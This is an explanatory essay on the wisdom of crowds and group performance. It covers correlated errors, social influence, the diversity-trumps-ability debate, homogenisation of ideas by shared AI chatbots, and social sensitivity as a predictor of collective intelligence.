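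Romaniega criticises Page for a lecture that attributed the madness of crowds to people being wrong in the same way, because a crowd can also be badly wrong when its members disagree widely. But Page made the same point in a later book, *The Diversity Bonus*, where he warns that choosing the most diverse group makes even less sense than choosing the most accurate individuals.

Using squared errors also makes the gain from averaging look more dependable than it is. When errors are not squared, averaging helps only if some people guess too high and others too low. If the true value is 100 and the three estimates are 120, 130 and 150, the members are off by 20, 30 and 50, or 33.3 on average, and their average estimate is also off by 33.3.

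### How shared errors limit a crowd

The identity describes one set of estimates after the fact. To predict how a group will do over many questions, one needs to know how members' errors go together. Suppose that nobody is systematically too high or too low, that each member's errors have a variance of *σ*², and that any two members' errors have a correlation of *ρ* (the Greek letter rho). The average of *n* estimates then has an error variance of:

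*σ*² [1/*n* + *ρ*(*n* − 1)/*n*]

The first term comes from the *n* individual variances and the second from the *n*(*n* − 1) ways of pairing one member's error with another's. If the errors are uncorrelated, the second term is zero and the variance shrinks towards zero as the group grows. But the variance never falls below *ρσ*² when the correlation is positive, however large the group gets.

Now suppose 25 people each have a typical error of 10 (the square root of the variance), and their errors have a correlation of 0.1. The group's error variance is 100 × (0.04 + 0.096) = 13.6, so its typical error is about 3.7. Then all 25 start consulting the same adviser. Each person's typical error falls to 7, but the correlation rises to 0.5 because they now tend to err in the same direction. The group's error variance becomes 49 × (0.04 + 0.48) = 25.5, so its typical error rises to about 5.0 even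 though every member has become more accurate.

This happens because each error has a private part and a shared part, and averaging across people reduces only the private part. The adviser cut the variance of the private part from 90 to 24.5 but raised that of the shared part from 10 to 24.5. For a person working alone, total variance falls from 100 to 49. A large group had already averaged away most of the private part, so the variance of its average rises from about 10 to about 24.5.

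| Group size | Typical error without the adviser | Typical error with the adviser |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10.0 | 7.0 |
| 4 | 5.7 | 5.5 |
| 5 | 5.3 | 5.4 |
| 25 | 3.7 | 5.0 |
| Very large | 3.2 | 4.9 |

The adviser helps groups of up to four people and hurts larger ones. The adviser would help the group of 25 if the correlation rose only to 0.24, or if the advice brought individual errors below about 5.1 despite a correlation of 0.5. Better still, the group could collect everyone's estimate first and then count the adviser's as a 26th. The adviser might be a consultant, a newspaper or a chatbot. The next section covers what researchers have measured for chatbots.

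### When members see each other's answers

People also influence each other directly. *A normative theory of luck* (2023) distinguishes two reasons why people shift their answers towards those of others. They may think the others know more, or they may feel uncomfortable disagreeing. In both cases, their answers become more alike, but the effect on the group's average depends on who shifts and how far.

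Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla see their average of 110 and each moves halfway towards it. Their estimates of 80, 100 and 150 become 95, 105 and 130. These are closer on average to the true value of 100, but the group's average is still 110. If each moves halfway again, the estimates become 102.5, 107.5 and 120. The three now nearly agree, but all their estimates are too high. A manager who took agreement as a sign of accuracy would be more confident in an average that was no more accurate than before.

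In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Jan Lorenz, Heiko Rauhut and colleagues asked 144 students in Zurich factual questions about Swiss geography and crime, and paid them for accuracy. Everyone answered each question five times. Between rounds, some saw no information about other people's answers, some saw their group's average, and some saw every answer. Among those who saw the average or every answer, estimates became more similar without the group's estimate becoming more accurate. The correct answer tended to end up nearer the edge of the range of estimates, while the students became more confident.

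Individuals can still benefit from seeing each other's answers. In *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour* (2016), people in groups of six estimated proportions over three rounds and saw each other's answers between rounds. The median individual error fell from 11.9 to 10.0 and then to 9.8, on a scale of 0 to 100. This is consistent with Lorenz's result, because individuals can improve by moving towards an average that doesn't change.

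Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola found in *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds* (2017) that the average itself can improve. In their experiment, 1,360 people made estimates online, many of them in networks of 40. In decentralised networks, everyone saw the average answer of the same number of neighbours. In centralised ones, one person was connected to everybody and so had far more influence than anyone else. The decentralised groups became more accurate because people with poor first estimates changed them more than people with good ones. If Ben keeps his correct answer of 100 while Ana and Carla move halfway to the group's average of 110, the average falls to 108.3.

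In the centralised networks, the group moved towards the central person's estimate, whether or not that was an improvement. If everyone moves halfway towards Carla's 150, the average rises to 130, but if they move halfway towards Ana's 80, it falls to 95. Ana is not an expert, but her error happens to offset the others'.

Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, tried to reconcile the conflicting results by reanalysing four experiments with 2,885 participants. They found that the effect of a network's structure depends on how the first estimates are distributed. First estimates often have a long tail of very high guesses, as *Social Influence and the Collective Dynamics of Opinion Formation* (2013) found for most of its 32 questions. Suppose nine people correctly guess 100 and one guesses 1,000. The average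 is 190, but following one person at random would give the right answer nine times out of ten. Depending on one person is therefore not always worse than averaging, although the median here is also 100 and avoids the risk of following the wrong person.

The safest practice is for people to write down their estimates before hearing anyone else's. This takes little effort, and after a discussion the group can compare the original estimates with the revised ones to see whether members agreed from the start or only after hearing each other.

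### Do diverse groups beat able ones?

Diversity can also help a group search for a solution, such as an engine design, even though designs can't be averaged as estimates can. One member may see how to improve a design on which another is stuck. Page (2007), in *Making the Difference*, attributes this gain to members combining their problem-solving tools, not to spreading risk as an investor does with a portfolio of shares.

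Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, made a bolder argument that people often shorten to "diversity trumps ability". In their model, each possible solution has a value. A problem solver starts from one solution and moves to better ones until no improvement is within reach. Members of a group can take turns, each starting where the last one stopped, and the group is stuck only when every member is. The theorem has four conditions:

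- Solvers never make a solution worse, and a second turn by the same solver straight after the first changes nothing.
- No solver finds the best solution from every starting point.
- For any solution other than the best, at least one solver in the pool can move on from it.
- One solver has a higher average score than all the others.

Suppose we draw many solvers at random from this pool, allowing repeats, and form a team from the best of them. We then draw a second team of the same size at random. With probability one, there are sizes for the teams and the first draw at which the random team does better. The proof is that a large enough random team will include everyone needed to reach the best solution, while the top performers in a large enough first draw will all be copies of the single best solver, who sometimes gets stuck.

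Hong and Page also ran a simulation with 2,000 points on a circle, each with a random value between 0 and 100. Each of the 1,320 possible solvers was an ordered list of three different step lengths between 1 and 12. The solver (1, 4, 11), for example, checks the points one, four and eleven steps ahead in turn, and moves whenever the new value is higher. On average, teams of the ten best solvers reached a value of 92.6, and teams of ten random solvers reached 94.5. When steps could be up to 20 long, the random teams led by more, with an average of 96.1 against 93.5.

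The teams of best solvers lost to the random teams because their members resembled each other and got stuck in the same places. But the random teams' members were also almost as able. In one typical run, the best solver scored 87.3 alone and the worst 84.3, a smaller gap than often exists between real job applicants.

#### Thompson's objections

In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson rejected both the theorem and its applications. She began with a counterexample. If two solutions have equal values, one solver may move from the first to the second and another may move back. Someone can always move, as the third condition requires, but nobody reaches the best solution. The theorem holds if no two solutions have the same value.

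The second objection was that the corrected theorem is trivial. Thompson illustrates this with six solvers, one for each face of a die. Rolling the die 50 times very probably gives a team that includes all six solvers, and such a team always finds the best solution. Rolling it 10,000 times and keeping the best 50 very probably gives 50 copies of the single best solver. Those copies do no better than one solver working alone, so the team with all six unsurprisingly beats them. An employer cannot hire 50 copies of one applicant, so the theorem offers no guidance on hiring.

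Thompson also argued that the simulation demonstrates the benefits of randomness rather than diversity. When she built teams to be as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's measure, they did worse than the median random team. The simulation usually violates the theorem's third condition, because every solver can get stuck at the same point, so the theorem cannot explain the simulation's result.

#### The replies

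Daniel Kuehn replied in 2017 that a simple tie-breaking rule resolves the counterexample, since people can choose between options they like equally. Romaniega answered that choosing between the two tied solutions doesn't help if the best solution is a third one that nobody can reach from either. Assuming instead that somebody can always improve on any solution short of the best repairs the theorem, but it also makes the result more obvious.

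The reply on randomness is stronger. In *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019), Grim, Singer and colleagues noticed a flaw in the diversity measure that Thompson had taken from Hong and Page. It compares step lengths position by position, so (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2) count as completely different even though they contain the same steps. When they built teams to cover as many different step lengths as possible, those teams clearly beat the random ones. So in this model, diversity does explain the random teams' success.

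Grim and colleagues also reproduced the original result, with random teams winning on 97.6% of 1,000 random landscapes (their term for a set of points and values). But they question whether the "best" solvers had any skill. On a random landscape, a solver's score doesn't predict how it will do on the next one, so the best solvers are just the luckiest. Expertise should carry over to new cases, as when an expert on fuel economy can judge next year's cars as well as this year's.

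They therefore made the landscapes smoother, so that neighbouring points had similar values. Success on one landscape then predicted success on another, and beyond a certain smoothness the teams of top performers won, though only narrowly (0.760 against 0.756 in one case). When a wider range of step lengths was allowed, the random teams did better again. Which kind of team wins therefore depends on how regular the problem is and how many methods are available.

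Other researchers disagree about what the model is useful for. Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022) replicated it in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* and conclude that it provides no reliable evidence of when diversity beats ability. Barrett (2025) argues in *What Can We Learn from the Diversity Trumps Ability Theorem?* that critics have been too quick to dismiss it as irrelevant to real democracies.

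Thompson seems right that the theorem adds little to its assumptions and that employers cannot use it to decide whom to hire. But the simulation usefully illustrates that picking people one at a time by the same test can produce a team with the same blind spots. How much this matters depends on the task. According to *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* (2012), earlier research found that diversity mattered more than ability for estimating quantities, while ability tended to matter more for difficult technical problems.

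### Cognitive and demographic diversity

In the model, diversity means only differences in how solvers search, not demographic differences such as age, sex and ethnicity. People sometimes cite Hong and Page as evidence that demographically diverse teams perform better, but that conclusion also assumes that people with different backgrounds approach the problem differently. Hong and Page consider this plausible in some cases. They also warn that groups with diverse identities often have more conflict, poorer communication and less trust, none of which their model includes.

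*The Effects of Team Diversity on Team Outcomes* (2007), an early meta-analysis by Sujin and Irwin Horwitz, found that teams performed better when members differed in task-related attributes, such as expertise and education. It found no significant relationship between performance and demographic diversity.

*The Relationship Between Team Diversity and Team Performance* (2024), a meta-analysis by Lukas Wallrich and colleagues, covered 615 reports. It found that demographic, job-related and cognitive diversity all had positive average correlations with performance, but each was below .1. A correlation of .1 accounts for 1% of the variation in performance between teams. The correlations were somewhat higher for complex tasks and for work that required creativity. On this evidence, knowing only that one team is more diverse than another barely helps predict which will perform better.

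The small averages probably hide both gains and losses. *Network structure shapes the impact of diversity in collective learning* (2024) notes that individual studies have found effects in both directions. The measures are also indirect, since knowing whether two engineers have the same degree doesn't tell us whether they make the same mistakes. When members have answered the same questions before, a manager can count how often they were wrong together, which is closer to what the correlated-error formula requires than a list of their degrees or ages.

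## How shared AI models affect the diversity of ideas

A chatbot that many people consult can make each person more accurate but the group less accurate, as the adviser in the last section did. Researchers who study creative work worry about a similar effect they call homogenisation, in which different people's outputs become more alike, whether or not their quality changes.

The argument that shared AI models harm groups by making ideas less diverse has four premises: language models' answers are more alike than people's, people adopt those answers, groups need the variety that is lost, and that loss outweighs what individuals gain in quality. Researchers have good evidence for the first two premises, but they know much less about whether groups lose anything that matters.

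### Models compared with people

People might produce more varied work if they use different chatbots than if they all use the same one. Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, tested this by giving three creativity tests to 22 models and 102 people. The tasks were to list unusual uses for an object such as a fork, to write a chain of words in which each suggests the next, and to name ten words as unrelated as possible. The main comparison used seven models from seven developers, because models from the same developer might resemble each other for trivial reasons.

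Wenger and Kenett measured how similar texts were with an embedding model, a program that turns a text into a long list of numbers. Texts with similar content get similar lists, so the distance between two lists is close to 0 when the texts are nearly the same and close to 1 when they have little in common.

| Test | Average distance between two models | Average distance between two people | Originality of models | Originality of people |
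| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unusual uses | 0.459 | 0.738 | 0.711 | 0.696 |
| Word chain | 0.534 | 0.835 | 0.603 | 0.637 |
| Unrelated words | 0.665 | 0.819 | 0.801 | 0.753 |

Wenger and Kenett found that AI models' individual answers were about as original as people's but far more similar to each other, by 1.4 to 2.2 standard deviations depending on the test. Stock phrasing explains some of this similarity. When the researchers kept only one-word answers to the unusual-uses test, the gap narrowed but was still large, at 0.708 against 0.850.

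Using models from different developers added little variety. On unusual uses, five models from Meta's Llama family had an average distance of 0.441, compared with 0.445 for models from different developers. However, according to PsyPost, the published version of the study found a clearer similarity among models from the same company. Seven models make only 21 pairs, and the models date from 2024. They all received identical instructions, whereas real users phrase their requests differently.

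*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) lists several likely causes of the similarity between models. Developers train on overlapping collections of web pages, many derived from a public archive called Common Crawl. They also use similar designs and training methods.

Studies of single models have also found that AI output is less diverse than people's. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) combined five datasets and found that ideas from GPT-3 or GPT-4 were less diverse than people's in every one, by 0.4 to 5.5 standard deviations. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) describes three studies in which each human essay added two to eight times as much variety to the pool as an essay by GPT-4.

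#### Similar content in different words

The Decoder reports that a large study led by Liwei Jiang found models from different companies converging on the same concepts, sometimes in identical phrasing. Jiang's team called this the "Artificial Hivemind". *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) argues that such studies rely too heavily on embeddings. Human raters gave one pair of answers with an embedding similarity of 0.85 only 3 out of 5 for similarity of meaning and 1 out of 5 for similarity of form.

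They compared 18 recent models on 25 measures, including sentence content, exact wording and layout. To put these on one scale, they calculated:

*N* = (*D*random − *D*between) / (*D*random − *D*within)

Each *D* is an average distance between two answers. The answers come from one model and one prompt for *D*within, two models and one prompt for *D*between, and any models and any prompts for *D*random. *N* is 1 if switching models adds no distance between answers, and 0 if two models' answers to the same prompt are as far apart as answers to unrelated prompts.

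Measured with embeddings, *N* is (0.895 − 0.176) / (0.895 − 0.101), or about 0.91. It is 0.34 for overlap in exact phrases and about 0.1 for how answers open and close. So the models produce much the same content in different words.

This helps with a disagreement about whether models are becoming more alike. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (2026) found that models' answers to open-ended prompts had grown more similar since 2023. Qiu and colleagues followed five families of models from 2024 to 2026 and found that each model had become more repetitive, while different models had moved apart on 14 of the 21 measures that changed significantly. The models' broad content still converged, while their wording and some of the finer content diverged. But the study did not compare models with people, so it cannot show whether the gap that Wenger and Kenett found has narrowed.

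### What people take from a model

People can ignore a chatbot's suggestions, so similar models don't necessarily make their users' ideas more similar. In the best-known early test of this, *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. Some wrote alone, some could request one three-sentence idea from GPT-4, and some could request up to five. Of those with access to GPT-4, 88% requested at least one idea. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing which writers had received help.

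Access to five AI-generated story ideas raised stories' ratings for novelty by 8.1% and for usefulness by 9.0%. Usefulness meant roughly whether a publisher could turn the story into a book. The gains went mainly to writers who had scored low on a creativity test beforehand. The most creative writers' stories did well with or without AI.

The stories also became more alike. Doshi and Hauser scored each story's similarity to the average of the others in its condition on a scale of 0 to 100. Similarity rose by 0.87 points with one AI idea and 0.72 with up to five. The unaided stories' scores spanned 8.1 points, so the increases equal 11% and 9% of that range. This comparison is rough, because a single unusual story can widen the range.

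Writers who used AI also produced stories closer to the suggestions they had received, but they rated their own stories as no more or less novel than unaided writers rated theirs. The writers did not see each other's stories, so they had no way of noticing that the stories were becoming more alike. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, in which each writer does better by using AI while readers get a smaller range of stories.

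#### The combined evidence

de Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, combined 61 effect sizes from 19 studies that compared people working with and without generative AI. They found a small homogenising effect, which a conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), puts at 0.334 standard deviations. If similarity scores follow a bell curve, a random AI-assisted piece would be more like the others in its group than a random unaided piece would be about 59% of the time. With no effect, the figure would be 50%.

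The size of the effect depended on the task. *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* (Dolan, 2026) describes the comparison of four types of task: divergent thinking, idea generation, writing and visual art. Homogenisation was strongest in idea generation, where people try to solve a defined problem such as improving public transport, and weaker when they listed creative uses for a paperclip. A hospital committee's work is closer to the transport problem, so the overall average may understate the effect on such committees.

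The review also found that essays and artworks produced outside the laboratory became slightly more similar after AI tools spread. A few studies suggest that the similarity persists when people move on to a new task without AI. Both findings rest on few studies, and a before-and-after comparison can pick up other changes over the same years.

An earlier meta-analysis, *Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025), found a much larger loss of diversity. It covered 28 studies with 8,214 participants and estimated that AI raised creative performance by 0.27 standard deviations and lowered the diversity of ideas by 0.86. Both reviews found that AI reduces diversity, but the size of the effect probably depends a good deal on how people use the AI.

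### As more people adopt the same AI

Most of these experiments compare a group in which everyone has AI with one in which nobody does. In a real organisation, some people use it and others don't. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues, 2026) studied cases between these two extremes. Participants wrote very short stories or proposed hypotheses, for example about why stars might be vanishing from the sky one by one. The researchers collected about 50 answers to each task under each way of working with AI.

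They defined diversity as the average difference between two answers drawn at random. If a fraction *x* of people use the AI, both answers come from users with probability *x*², both come from non-users with probability (1 − *x*)², and otherwise there is one of each. Therefore:

diversity = (1 − *x*)² *D*H + *x*² *D*A + 2*x*(1 − *x*) *D*HA

*D*H is the average difference between two unaided answers, *D*A between two answers made with AI, and *D*HA between an unaided answer and one made with AI. If *D*H and *D*HA are both 1 and *D*A is one third, the formula reduces to 1 − ⅔*x*². These values are close to the results for people who copy an answer from OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

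| Share of people who copy the AI's answer | Diversity compared with nobody using AI |
| --- | --- |
| 25% | 96% |
| 50% | 83% |
| 75% | 63% |
| 100% | 33% |

The loss of variety grows with the square of the share of people who use the AI, because two people's answers can duplicate each other through the AI only if both used it. A hospital that tried a chatbot with a quarter of its staff would see almost no loss of variety, and could wrongly conclude that a full rollout was safe.

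The researchers built these mixtures from separate groups of people, so they also ran a version in which participants chose for themselves whether to accept an answer they could copy. Half accepted, and diversity was 84% of the unaided level, almost exactly the level predicted from the mixture.

Embedding distances can be hard to interpret, so three people also sorted sets of 20 hypotheses into groups that expressed the same idea. They sorted unaided answers into 7.5 groups on average and answers copied from GPT-5.4 into 1.8. The main experiment used a different model, the Chinese Qwen3, whose answers were also repetitive. For example, three of its hypotheses about the vanishing stars involved dark matter moving across the galaxy.

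#### Who writes the final answer

In the main experiment, people who edited the AI's draft and people who wrote a draft for the AI to finish both produced more varied work than people who copied the AI's draft, but less varied work than people who worked without AI.

The best arrangement for diversity was for the AI to supply ideas and people to write the answer. When everyone worked this way, hypotheses were more varied than without AI, and stories were only slightly less varied. When people supplied the ideas and the AI wrote the answer, diversity was lower for both hypotheses and stories.

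This seems to conflict with Doshi and Hauser's experiment, in which the AI also supplied ideas and people did the writing. The results may differ because of how much the AI supplied. GPT-4 gave their writers a three-sentence opening, which can determine the characters and plot. In Nguyen and colleagues' study, the ideas were phrases of three to five words, and people could ask for more.

However, answers were rated lower when people received only short ideas than when they could copy a full answer. In the version where people could choose, two thirds accepted the ideas, and the rated quality of all answers together was 5% below the unaided level. When people could copy a full answer, it was 24% above that level. In the mixed groups, the estimate for short ideas was more favourable, at 5% above the unaided level, but still far below the result for copying.

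### Wording, ideas and errors

Whether a group loses something it needs depends on what has become alike:

- **Wording.** If every member of the hospital committee writes a memo in the same chatbot style, the memos are dull to read, but the committee still has as many possible sites to consider.
- **Ideas.** If every chatbot suggests the same three sites, the committee may never discuss a fourth. This matters when a group searches for a solution, as in Hong and Page's model.
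- **Errors.** If every chatbot overestimates the number of patients at one site, averaging the members' estimates won't correct the mistake. This is the problem in the correlated-error formula.

Most of the evidence so far concerns ideas, though it partly reflects wording too. Wenger and Kenett, Doshi and Hauser, and many of the studies in the 2026 meta-analysis used embeddings or similar text measures, which are affected by both. Qiu and colleagues separated wording from content, and the sorting exercise by Nguyen and colleagues measured ideas alone. None of these experiments measured errors, because a story or an unusual use for a fork can't be wrong in the way an estimate can.

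In *Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building*, Li, Zoumpoulis and colleagues (2026) measured the errors that 25 language models and 73 social scientists (60 doctoral students and 13 senior researchers) made on the same task. Participants predicted which features of an academic paper, such as its field or the share of women among its authors, are associated with whether it discusses racial or gender inequality. They also wrote theories to explain their predictions. Li and colleagues scored the predictions against patterns from a statistical analysis of a large collection of papers.

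The AI theories were much more alike than the human ones. A clustering program grouped theories with similar content and left isolated ones out. It placed 92% to 100% of the AI theories in a dense core, depending on the task, but only 10% to 32% of the human ones. The rest of the human theories formed a long tail of distinct explanations. Seeing the actual results made people's theories somewhat more alike, but they remained much more varied than the models'.

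The predictions were scored from −1 (every direction wrong) to 1 (perfect), with 0 for guessing:

| Prediction | Average person | Average model | All people combined | All models combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Race, single features | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Gender, single features | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Race, pairs of features | 0.13 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.53 |
| Gender, pairs of features | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.02 |

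On single features for race, the average person and the average model did equally well, but combining predictions added 0.17 to the people's score and only 0.06 to the models'. People kept their advantage on single features when the researchers compared crowds of equal size, so the number of contributors doesn't explain the difference. The models' errors were less diverse than the people's on all four tasks, and crowds with more diverse errors gained more from combining their predictions, as the correlated-error formula would lead one to expect.

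People also shared some errors. Only 18 of the 98 human and AI contributors thought that the share of female authors would help predict whether a paper discussed race, although it was one of the strongest predictors. Most contributors seem to have assumed that the authors' gender would help predict whether a paper discussed gender, and their race whether it discussed race.

The study covers one research project and compares people with models, not people who use AI with people who don't. It is good evidence that models share errors on this task, but it doesn't show whether their users would pick up those errors. That presumably depends on how carefully users check the models' output.

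### When the loss outweighs the gain

The same experiment shows that a more diverse group does not always score higher. On pairs of features for race, the average model was so much better than the average person that the combined models also outscored the combined people, 0.53 to 0.35, although this gap could be due to chance. On single features for race, the average model was barely better than the average person, and the combined people scored higher.

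When a group needs only one idea that works, an AI that improves each person's ideas can still lower the group's chance of success by making those ideas more alike. Suppose ten hospital employees each suggest a way to reduce missed appointments, and each has a 20% chance of finding one that works. If their chances are independent, there is an 89% chance that at least one suggestion works (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Now suppose an AI raises each person's chance to 30%, but only three of the ten suggestions are different. The chance of at least one success falls to 66% (1 − 0.7³). The AI would help this group only if at least seven of the suggestions were different.

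But if the ten people work at ten hospitals and each uses their own suggestion, the overlap does no harm, and the expected number of hospitals with a working solution rises from two to three. The literature review *Artificial Intelligence and Employee Innovation* similarly treats AI as both an equaliser and a homogeniser, whose value depends on whether an organisation wants to raise the average quality of routine creative work.

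Both sides of this balance are hard to measure. Most of the experiments measured quality by readers' ratings. In Li and colleagues' study, raters who didn't know the source preferred the AI theories, which were longer and had more causal steps. But theories with more steps did not come with more accurate predictions, so some of the gain in rated quality may reflect better presentation.

Measuring diversity with embeddings can also mislead, because a nonsensical answer counts as different from a good one. Qiu and colleagues cite earlier research showing that overall diversity can fall without diversity falling among good answers. A better test would have groups, some with AI and some without, choose one idea and put it into practice. Neither Doshi and Hauser nor Nguyen and colleagues ran such a test.

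### Ways to keep ideas varied

Asking models to be original makes their answers differ from one another a little more. Wenger and Kenett told the models that they were taking a creativity test and that the highest score would earn $200. The average distance between different models' answers on the unusual uses task rose from 0.459 to 0.576, still well below the 0.738 for people. Oddly, telling the models to be bland and unoriginal also raised the distance, to 0.492.

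A more effective method is to give different users different AIs. Nguyen and colleagues tested an agent that picked at random from five models and a large set of personas, such as a crime-novel enthusiast from Washington. When people copied its answers, adding personas to Qwen3 recovered diversity equal to 24% of the unaided level for hypotheses and 31% for stories. Adding the other four models recovered another 20% for hypotheses and 15% for stories. In the sorting exercise, 20 answers from a mixture of ten models with personas fell into 7.2 groups, close to the 7.5 for people.

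This is compatible with the finding that changing supplier makes little difference. Several models can be much more alike than several people are and still give more varied answers than one model answering repeatedly. The method also works only if someone arranges for users to get different versions, since most people will probably stay with the default. Personas may do little to reduce errors, because a model playing a crime-novel enthusiast could still repeat a wrong population figure from its training data.

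Designers can also change what the AI contributes. In *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025), people developed product ideas with a chatbot that asked them questions instead of making suggestions. Their ideas were more varied after they used the chatbot than before. People answer questions from their own knowledge, which differs from person to person.

Changing how models are trained is another possible remedy. Qiu and colleagues compared successive training stages in two sets of models and found that later stages generally made the content of answers more alike. Developers could reward variety at those stages, and some researchers have tried this. But Nguyen and colleagues point out that those studies tested models without human users. A more varied model would not help much if its users all picked the same kind of suggestion. Variety is also unwelcome on factual questions, where two nurses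 who ask about the same dose should get the same answer.

People often want to be different. A novelist or an advertiser gains little from an idea that everyone else has had, and may avoid the obvious suggestion. Doshi and Hauser paid no bonus for originality, so their experiment may understate how much people try to be different. But people can avoid the common answer only if they know what it is, and someone working alone with a chatbot usually doesn't. Li and colleagues suggest rewarding scientists both for accurate predictions and for theories that differ from the group's average. A hospital could reward staff forecasts in a similar way. This wouldn't work for choices whose results nobody will check, because the hospital would be rewarding people just for being unusual.

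## Social sensitivity and equal participation

Varied ideas help a group only if members voice them and the others take them in. In 2010, Woolley's team reported three predictors of collective intelligence (c): skill at reading emotions, equal speaking turns, and the share of women. Later studies support skill at reading emotions better than the other two.

### How researchers measure them

Social sensitivity is skill at reading what other people feel and think. Theory of mind is the ability to represent what another agent knows, believes and intends. The two overlap, but a person can notice that a colleague is uneasy without realising that the colleague hasn't seen the budget.

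Most of this research measures social sensitivity with the Reading the Mind in the Eyes test, which autism researchers designed. Test takers see 36 photographs of faces cropped to the eyes and, for each one, pick one of four words for a mental state, such as guilt or curiosity. Guessing would give about nine right answers, and 272 adults in the Boston area averaged 24.9. A group's score is the average of its members' scores.

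To measure how equally members took turns speaking, Woolley and colleagues had some groups wear badges that recorded who was speaking, then calculated the variance in the number of turns per member. If Ana, Ben and Carla take 20 turns each, the variance is zero. If they take 40, 15 and 5, it is about 217. The measure is flawed because a group that takes twice as many turns in the same proportions gets four times the variance.

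### The original correlations and later ones

In *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines?*, David Engel and colleagues repeated the measurements in 68 groups of four. They randomly assigned each group to work around a table or by text chat. Instead of counting turns, they used the standard deviation of members' speaking time or of the number of words they typed. The correlations with c were:

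| | Eyes test | Unequal participation | Share of women |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Woolley and colleagues | .26 | −.41 | .23 |
| Engel and colleagues, face to face | .53 | −.30 | .20 |
| Engel and colleagues, online | .55 | −.41 | .41 |

The correlations have the same sign, but the samples are small. The 2010 figure for speaking turns comes only from the groups that wore badges. Its p-value suggests there were 30 to 40 such groups, in which case the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from about −.1 to −.65. When Woolley's team entered all three predictors together, only the Eyes test remained statistically significant.

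Members of the online groups sat in a large room among people from other groups, didn't know who their teammates were and could only type. Yet the Eyes test predicted these groups' c scores as well as it did for groups whose members could see each other. Engel and colleagues concluded that the test measures a broader social skill that includes inferring what a message leaves unsaid. But it might also measure non-social abilities, such as vocabulary or intelligence, that would help in a text chat too. The researchers controlled for how groups communicated but not for members' IQ.

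Groups that talked more had higher c scores, with correlations of .52 face to face and .47 online. When the researchers controlled for the amount of talk and how evenly members shared it, Eyes test scores still predicted c online but were no longer a significant predictor face to face. Unequal participation had no significant effect of its own in either setting.

Other laboratories have had less success. Rowe and colleagues tested the same three predictors in their 29 student groups, as did Bates and Gupta in their 106 groups. *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* (Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues, 2025) reports that Rowe's team found no link between c and either social sensitivity or equal turns, and that Bates and Gupta found no significant link for any of the three. Rowe's sample was too small to show much, but Bates and Gupta's larger sample makes their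 result harder to dismiss.

### People who raise their teams' results

A correlation between a group's average Eyes score and its results doesn't show that any particular member made a difference. Weidmann and Deming (2021), in *Team Players*, tested whether individual members matter by moving people between teams. They first tested people alone on memorising material, completing patterns of shapes and finding the highest value of a hidden function. Then they randomly assigned each person to up to four groups of three, over two visits. The analysis covered 255 people and 343 groups.

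Weidmann and Deming predicted each group's score from its members' individual scores. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla are predicted to score 60 points together but score 65. Any of the three could be responsible, or they may have been lucky. But if Ben's next three groups, with different teammates, also beat their predictions, Ben is probably the reason. Weidmann and Deming call someone like Ben a team player.

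A person who scored one standard deviation higher on the team-player index raised a group's results by 0.13 standard deviations, about 65% as much as the same difference in task skill. The index correlated only .05 with IQ and had no significant relationship with gender, age, education or any of three personality traits. It correlated .16 with the Eyes test, which accounts for under 3% of the differences between people. The true link with the Eyes test may be stronger, because three or four groups per person give only a rough estimate of who is a team player.

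The planned check on a new task was inconclusive. Eighty-five groups tried to break a code, and those whose members were better team players on average scored slightly higher, but the difference could easily have been due to chance (p = .185). The paper's claim that social skills matter about as much as IQ is based on the same 85 groups. An extra standard deviation of either was associated with code-breaking scores about 0.2 standard deviations higher, with a margin of error just as large.

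The study also suggests that team players help mainly by getting others to try harder, though the experiment wasn't designed to separate the possible explanations. In the memory task, most groups split up the material, so that one person studied the words, another the pictures and another the stories. People remembered more when their teammates had high Eyes scores, even though those teammates were studying different material. Groups with a strong team player were also less likely to rush the shapes task (5% did, against 13% of other groups). However, socially skilled groups were not noticeably better at giving each job to the person best suited to it.

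### Social skill, vocabulary or intelligence?

Blanchard and colleagues list several criticisms of the Eyes test. People without autism often score near the top, which would make it hard to distinguish between them. Items that should measure the same skill often correlate weakly with each other. The test also mixes emotion recognition with empathy and vocabulary, since a person can recognise an expression without knowing the right word for it.

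These problems don't affect every study equally. In the Boston sample, people averaged 24.9 out of 36 with a standard deviation of 5.2, so few can have scored near the maximum. Weidmann and Deming gave people links to dictionary definitions of all the words, which should have reduced the influence of vocabulary. IQ can't easily explain their result, because it barely correlated with the team-player index.

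Blanchard's team tested the idea with a different measure. They showed 210 psychology students in Sydney, working in 105 pairs, photographs of faces in which the top half showed one emotion and the bottom half another. The students named the emotion in one half, choosing from the same six common words. The pairs' c score came from three tasks with definite right answers, such as choosing the DVD player that best matched a customer's wishes.

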